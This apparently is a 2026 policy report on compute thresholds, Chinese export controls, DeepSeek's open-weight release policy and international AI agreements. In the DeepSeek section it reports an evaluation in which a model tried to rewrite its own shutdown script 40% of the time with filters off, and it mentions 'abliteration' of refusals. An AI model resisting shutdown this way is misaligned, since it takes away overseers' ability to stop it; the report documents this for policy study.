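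California's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical and they doubted that later training could improve a model by several generations. They wrote before most developers relied on reinforcement learning to teach long reasoning. Counting later training is probably the right choice now, but it helps only when that training uses a lot of compute, because an improvement that takes little compute barely changes the total.

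Compute thresholds also miss specialised biological models, because these need less compute than general-purpose models. Tools that predict protein structures, for example, generally need about a hundredth as much, and the quality of their data matters more. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The revoked executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because so many laboratories could exceed it. The EU and California have no separate threshold for biological models. Their frontier duties apply to general-purpose models, so lowering the general threshold would not cover narrow biological tools.

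### The defence: a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look, and that tests and risk assessments should then decide what safeguards a model needs. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions.

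This is a good defence against the objection that thresholds catch harmless models. A company whose model crosses the EU threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The defence is much weaker against the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never reach the second stage. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but California has no similar power. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation.

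Defenders also argue that regulators can move the threshold, but the reasons for moving it conflict. Regulators may need to lower it because better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, but also to raise it because cheaper chips bring more companies over it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

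Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to spare local companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. It listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in September. Raising it to 10^26 would reduce paperwork for European firms but also remove the presumption of systemic risk from V4-Pro and probably Kimi K3, leaving the Commission to designate such models one by one.

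### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute is. The EU's legal definition is already based on capability, and compute serves to create a presumption that a model meets it, so the Commission could rely more on tests without a new law.

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires access to models before release, agreed scores at which duties begin, and people who can get the best performance out of a model. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small can't examine every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, so it would need a quick way to choose which models to test. It could use public benchmark scores alongside training compute. Any new model whose scores matched those of a model already known to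 be dangerous would get a full test, however little compute its developer had used.

Testers can miss a dangerous model if they give it too little time, too few attempts or poor tools. Users may later find better tools, or fine-tune the model on material the testers never tried. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend testing models with such enhancements and repeating the tests periodically.

Another weakness of the EU definition is that it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which Heim and Koessler read as a standard that rises as those models improve. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might therefore no longer meet the definition once better models appeared. A fixed level of ability would be a better standard for biological weapons risks.

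### Regulating the developer instead

A rule can apply to a company and cover all its models. This suits duties such as protecting weights or controlling internal use, which depend on the company's conduct more than on any one training run. It also avoids arguments about whether a particular model took 9 or 11 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. SB 53 uses annual revenue, and legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing it. A laboratory with rich backers and few customers could build a frontier model and stay below the threshold. Spending on AI research would be a better sign of what a company can build, though the regulator would need to see the company's accounts and prevent it from splitting the work between subsidiaries. Neither measure would catch a small team that cheaply fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model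 into something more dangerous.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the compute thresholds, so each threshold narrows the law's coverage. If exceeding either were enough, the law would also cover a rich company's efficient model and a poorer company's very large one, but it would require more paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California still faces.

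### The classified US benchmark

The NSA's classified cyber tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order. Training compute is not formally part of these tests, so training a model efficiently doesn't help it avoid coverage. Because the tests are secret, their results should be more reliable than scores on public benchmarks.

To test a model, the government needs access to it before release, secure computers to run it on, skilled testers, and new tasks once models can do the old ones. Outsiders cannot check whether the pass mark is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

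The benchmark would miss a model whose danger was biological. The voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models and any model that a company chooses not to submit. The NSA could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, but the weights would already be public, so a high score could only help defenders prepare.

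## How does China control the release and export of its models?

China controls which AI services companies may offer to its public and, increasingly, which AI technology may leave the country. But its main AI rules do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register certain transfers abroad. The proposal is lenient towards open releases, so developers would still make most decisions about publishing weights themselves. In December one developer, DeepSeek, set out when it would withhold a model's weights.

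The government can also act without a specific rule. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by legal or other means. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see any of them as an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but officials may have known little about what the models could do. A private warning would leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell how many releases, if any, officials have stopped this way.

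### Rules for services inside China

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have governed the chatbots, image generators and similar services that companies offer to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and file details with the authorities before launch. Much of the regulation concerns content, and Webster describes the rules as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Censoring a chatbot's political answers may not stop it from writing code that exploits software vulnerabilities.

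The measures apply to services and exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public in China. A company can therefore meet its duties for a chatbot without anyone examining the model weights it publishes for download. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight*, the filing system is growing quickly but remains opaque to developers, and exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitors them properly.

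Chinese experts do recognise the wider dangers. In September 2025 the country's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which lists the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret the framework as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

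### The draft export catalogue

Export law gives the government stronger powers. China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology have kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001 (Ministry of Commerce, 2025). Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited category, and exporters need a licence for one in the restricted category. They may export any other technology freely but must register the contract. The ministries can tighten these controls quickly. Their July 2025 revision, which added methods for making battery materials, took effect the day they announced it (*关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*, 2025).

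The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives more detail on which AI technologies would be prohibited and which restricted.

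| Proposed treatment | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI agents for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted, licence needed | Large models classed as "important"; design of AI chips with stacked components |
| Easier licensing, in some cases automatic | Open-source AI; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; some joint research |
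| Outside the controls | Use through an API, website or app; lightweight models on a user's device; technology already in the public domain |

Some entries name dangerous capabilities directly. The AI list includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code and for finding software vulnerabilities. One biomedical entry would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes or strengthening their traits by growing them through many generations.

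Under the draft, a foreign company could send requests to a controlled model on DeepSeek's computers, but DeepSeek might need a licence before the company could install the same model on its own computers. The US letter of June 2026 did the reverse and restricted hosted access. China's approach would keep the weights in the country, but a foreign attacker could still use the model, and a foreign rival could still distil it.

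The draft's treatment of open releases matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities. An automatic licence normally goes to anyone who submits a proper application, so the government would learn about a release without really deciding whether to allow it. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer cover the technology. A licence could keep a capability from spreading only before the first release, and the draft proposes a light check at that point. A company presumably could not use an automatic licence to publish a model in the prohibited category, but most commercial models are unlikely to contain key sensitive state data. The ministries accepted public comments on the draft until 15 November.

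### The registration rule

Since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register the transfer in the Ministry of Commerce's online system. Yicai Global reports that the requirement covers sales of the technology to foreign owners, licences to use it abroad and changes in who controls it, and that it also applies to transfers that had begun but were not complete.

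DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relays the announcement, describes the registration as covering both open releases and licences for use abroad. It also calls the registration an "approval", which is probably an overstatement. The ministry learns from registration who is sending what abroad, but there is no sign that the process includes a test of what a model can do. The registration information would still be useful if Beijing later decided to restrict particular models.

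### Talks about a tiered system

Beijing has discussed further controls. In the month before 8 July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the possible limits covered both closed and more open models. One said officials also considered making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence.

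The scope of any limits was still under discussion, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. The ministry and the companies did not respond to Reuters.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed more specific rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a roundtable held in May by a division of the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing open-source AI into three tiers. For basic technology, developers would only have to file details with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

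Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of a biological or chemical weapon, or whose published weights could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Interpreted literally, the second criterion would cover most recent models that are good at programming.

Cheung and Wang think the tiered approach is gaining support, partly because the same CCTV-affiliated account explained it to a general audience in July. The October draft also has tiers, banning the export of some "core" models and restricting "important" ones. But it would make open releases easier to license, whereas Chen wanted the most advanced ones to pass a security assessment first.

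### Preventing misuse or keeping technology at home

The Ministry of Commerce cites misuse as one reason for the new controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the ministry's concern about systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure. The entries on malicious code and dangerous microbes support this explanation, as does the attention to weapons and loss of control in the 2025 framework, which Chinese experts wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

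The rest of the draft looks more like an effort to keep valuable technology in China. It covers solar cells, memory chips and gene therapies, which are commercially important but mostly not dangerous. Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, said updating the catalogue would help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. China had already taken similar steps in April, when it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June, when it tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese technology or data.

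Chinese officials' fear of Mythos is harder to interpret. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China, which controls on Chinese exports cannot prevent. The fear gives Beijing a reason to want a Chinese equivalent, and perhaps to keep it secret, but the aim would be military and economic advantage more than preventing misuse.

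The draft is probably meant more to keep technology in China than to prevent misuse. The known AI prohibitions depend mainly on whose data a model contains and which state bodies it serves, and a dangerous model may meet neither condition. But neither aim explains the lenient treatment of open releases, which give the technology to both competitors and criminals.

### Why Beijing gains from open release

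A shortage of computing power partly explains why Chinese companies release their models' weights. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of US compute and was two years behind. Epoch AI's estimates are higher, at about a seventh of the American total since 2022, and Liang had a reason to stress the need for money when speaking to investors. On either figure, Chinese companies benefit when outside developers improve their models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to models whose weights are public. Webster adds that a company with few chips struggles to serve many customers while training its next model. Releasing the weights eases this problem because customers can run the model on their own hardware.

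Open release also gives China influence abroad. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt such models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Access to models is the main thing China can offer members of the international AI organisation it founded in July.

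In China, government bodies, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut off their access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave users dependent on one company.

Chinese developers have their own commercial reasons to release models openly. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said that openness attracts attention that can lead to paid business, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's API if its models were closed.

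So far, Beijing has apparently judged that these benefits outweigh the danger. A senior Z.AI engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have enough compute to threaten China with such large models, and the United States already has better ones. Z.AI profits from open release, however, and the argument is weak for cybercrime because an attacker can rent the hardware cheaply.

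Webster thinks harm of this kind could change Beijing's mind, but sees political dissent as a less likely trigger because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to mobilise people online, with or without AI. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals or banks, the government would have a much stronger reason to restrict the next release. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) likewise warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that official support for open-weight models, which has contributed substantially to their success, may not last.

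### DeepSeek's release policy

While the state treats open release leniently, the developer's own policy is the main check on it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages "systemic risk", covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) describes the summary in detail. DeepSeek considers hosted access and open weights separately, so approval for one does not carry over to the other.

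For each of the four risk areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available anywhere. It then assigns one of three levels.

| Level | The model's standing in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
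| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the dangers it will not accept, from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines depend on where a model will operate, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages and prefer safeguards that still work after people download the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

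DeepSeek's online service uses filters that do not come with the downloaded weights, so the company promises to test every candidate for open release with the filters off. Concordia AI evaluated a version of V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request, and its assessment, published on 25 November, shows how much the filters can matter. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them, so testing only the online service would have greatly understated how often the downloadable model does this.

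The policy's main weakness is that its levels depend on what other companies have released. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker at hacking than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably be L1 in that area, and DeepSeek could publish its weights without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek can reasonably argue that such a release adds little danger, because attackers already have something better. But each new open model raises the level of danger that the next company can treat as ordinary. The strictest level may also rarely apply, since the best Chinese open-weight models are still months behind the frontier.

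Outsiders would find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product. The committee can invite outside experts, but they have no veto. DeepSeek does promise to keep its safety evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases, and to explain in each model's documentation which risks it tested and why it chose to publish.

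That would still improve on DeepSeek's record. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the company had earlier assessed the risks its models posed to public safety but did not disclose the results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* also criticised the company for not making clear whether it had tested its V3.2 model for safety.

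It is unclear whether the new policy is still in effect. On 4 December, the Shanghai news site Guancha reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have reconsidered it. Even if the policy returns unchanged, no law requires the company to keep it. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will honour such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

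### Other Chinese developers

Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have instead recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, so that open releases would be less dangerous. This could protect people even after users disable a model's refusals, provided the ability is gone. It may also make the models worse at ordinary programming, if Carlini and colleagues are right that hacking skill grows out of general coding ability.

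Moonshot has been less cautious in practice. It published Kimi K3's weights even though British and American testers had reported that the model's safeguards were weak, and followed it with the stronger K3.1 Pro. Z.AI helped write a risk framework for open-weight models but had published no safety framework of its own for GLM-5.2.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed for business reasons. ByteDance does not publish the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba offers Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January between technical staff who wanted to release the weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. Withheld weights are equally hard for an attacker to download whether the company's motive is revenue or safety, but a company that withholds them for revenue may publish them as soon as openness looks more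 profitable.

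## Which international agreements limit the spread of dangerous AI?

No international agreement now in force specifically limits who may publish the weights of a dangerous model or send them abroad. Governments issued several declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks, but none of this is legally binding. The only treaty devoted to AI has not taken effect and is mainly about human rights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, covers some hacking tools, but China is not a member and the controls do not apply to software in the public domain.

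An agreement can do little to slow the spread of a capability unless it covers the release or transfer of models and includes the countries that build the most capable ones. It also helps if the agreement is legally binding and somebody can check compliance.

| Agreement or body | Binding? | Covers release or transfer? | Can anyone check compliance? | Who is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | No | Parties would report to one another | China; the US has signed but not ratified |
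| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Yes, but each company sets its own limits | Only from what companies publish | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| Network of AI institutes | No | No | It compares test methods and does not inspect | China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Asks for tests before deployment | No | US, China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Mentions open weights but sets no limit | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | US, China, Google, Meta |
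| UN panel and proposed framework | No | Undecided | Independent oversight proposed | No country has committed itself yet |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Sets no known limits on models | No | No | US |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No | All other countries |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Probably not | Unclear | Independent checks proposed | Few major AI powers, if the G20 adopts it |
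| Wassenaar Arrangement | No, but members apply it through national law | Yes, for listed items that are not public | Members report some refused licences | China |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention still needed all three member-state ratifications. Some websites wrongly describe it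 as in force.

The Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to control distribution, because a country could ratify it and still let its companies publish any model weights they liked. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes rules that cover the whole life of an AI system, but their purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries may exempt activities that protect their national security, and they have some choice in how they apply the convention to private companies. The EU declared that it would apply it to them through its AI Act, so the convention adds little for companies that already have to follow the Act.

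### Promises in Seoul and Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.AI (then known as Zhipu), promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper, this pledge goes further than anything governments have signed since, because it covers the decision to release a model. But the companies set their own limits and faced no penalty for breaking them. They were due to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, yet Z.AI later released GLM-5.2 without having published one. California and the EU have since made similar duties legally binding.

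President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration by governments and companies, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies on the first day. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the list a day later. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

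The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers also promise to be able to shut down a model, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. On open weights, they only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of altering the weights so that a model stops refusing requests. The declaration contains no criteria for when a model is too dangerous to publish, and no request that anyone withhold one.

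Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, did sign, as did Hugging Face, which many other developers use to distribute theirs. A stronger declaration could have asked both companies to hold back models that failed an agreed test.

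Macron has suggested giving the Paris Call more force by making agreement to its principles a condition of access to markets. This might persuade a company that wants European customers, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its model weights away and earns its money in China.

### The network of AI institutes

The national institutes that test frontier models have worked together since 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call gives the network a role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. This matters because most countries cannot test a frontier model themselves and would have to rely on others' results.

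The network cannot inspect a company or delay a release. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights despite the joint British and American test results. Common tests would still help with any later treaty, since countries need a shared way to measure whatever they decide to limit.

### The United Nations and its rivals

The UN has a scientific panel, a forum for discussion and a proposal for common rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). It assesses evidence but does not make rules. It has warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Governments, companies and researchers held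 the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The second will be in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

In September, 21 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The text calls for companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment. It also urges UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models pass capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

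At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to turn the proposal into negotiations. Most estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, so they could match today's closed models before the framework is finished, even if negotiators meet the deadline.

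The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models as a condition of buying access to them. Barbados could refuse to buy hosted access without one, but it would have no such leverage over a model that people can download for free.

China also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025 and founded it in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. Limits on open releases are unlikely to start in this organisation, because they would take away much of what it can offer its members.

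### Washington, Beijing and the British plan

Because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, an agreement between the two countries could do more than a declaration by fifty others. Roytburg reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. During the visit they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

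An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital during a test that went wrong, Washington could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and neither government has announced any discussion of limits on open weights.

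Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to reach a wider agreement, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting. Three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20's main advantage is its membership, which includes the EU and the two countries missing from the Paris Call, the United States and China. But its declarations do not bind its members, and because it works by consensus, the United States or China could insist on removing any limit on releases.

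### What Wassenaar taught about hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, shows how countries might add dangerous AI models to a shared export control list. Its members decide by consensus which conventional weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to put on the list. Each member then writes the list into its own law, decides for itself whether to grant export licences, and tells the others about certain refusals.

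In 2013, after reports that repressive governments had bought Western spyware to watch dissidents, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". The entry covered the systems used to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. But the definition of intrusion software included programs that evade security measures and change how another program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. That also describes an ordinary exploit, which a security researcher may write to prove that a flaw is real.

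When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry in 2015, many security companies and researchers objected because an engineer might have needed a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company or a colleague abroad. Google warned that it could need thousands of licences, and HP withdrew from a hacking competition in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The department shelved its draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. The United States adopted its rule in 2021, eight years after the original entry.

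One country's proposal for applying the shared control list threatened defensive work. Italy, which had already applied the controls, had the opposite problem of licensing spyware too freely. It gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers.

An entry on AI models in the Wassenaar Arrangement would run into the same difficulty as the one on "intrusion software", since a model that finds flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Defining the entry by a test score might be clearer, but it would still cover many models that are good at programming. The arrangement also exempts software and technology in the public domain. An entry on weights could restrict the private sale of a closed model to a foreign buyer, but a company could probably avoid it by publishing the weights.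 Russia is a member and could block the entry, because decisions need consensus. The United States and some allies have already adopted matching controls on quantum computers and other technologies outside the arrangement, and they could do the same for weights.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear treaties work as well as they do partly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what is physically there:

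missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the gap between recorded and measured stock is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have diverted material. This method cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original file, and therefore the measured stock, unchanged.

Inspectors could count advanced chips and large data centres, much as they do nuclear material. Training a frontier model therefore resembles enriching uranium, at least while it requires a large installation. The comparison no longer holds after training, because the finished model is a set of files that can be copied.

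The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also rests on a shared interest of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted few countries to have the bomb and cooperated on this during the Cold War. Other countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and China may share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models from terrorists, but they differ on open weights, which help Chinese developers compete with better-supplied American ones. The treaty has not kept the bomb from every country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. A few such exceptions are dangerous but leave most countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a single country that allows a model's weights to be released openly can make the model available to everyone.

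### The comparison with biological weapons

Once model weights exist, they resemble germs in that both can multiply from a single sample and have many legitimate uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, addresses this dual use by restricting the purposes for which countries may hold biological agents. Countries may not develop or keep agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, transfer such agents to anyone, or help anyone acquire them. An AI treaty could likewise permit a model for one use and prohibit it for another. That works poorly for published models, because publishers cannot know what each user intends.

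The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. American and Chinese AI companies would probably raise the same objection to foreign inspectors.

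Some dual-use technologies can still be inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention's own agency inspects ordinary chemical plants as well as military stocks. Plants and their products are easier to check than microbe collections or files, so an AI agreement that borrowed from the convention would do better to inspect data centres than to search for copies of weights.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, might already cover a few AI models. It requires all UN members to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related technology. A country could cite the resolution as a reason to put a model that gives expert help with pathogens on its national control list. But the resolution was written long before such models existed, and no country has to interpret it that way.

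### What verification would require

A treaty restricting the release of dangerous models' weights would be easier to verify than a ban on building the models. A company that publishes weights wants people to find them, so other governments would usually notice a breach within hours. But users would already have downloaded copies by then, so the main inspections would have to happen before publication.

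The parties to an agreement would first need a common test and a score above which nobody could publish a model. Inspectors would need access to the finished model, skilled people to run the test and enough time to try fine-tuning the model. They would then record a cryptographic hash of the approved weights, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone could later use it to check that a company had published the version that passed. An anonymous leak would be harder to handle because the government responsible could deny involvement.

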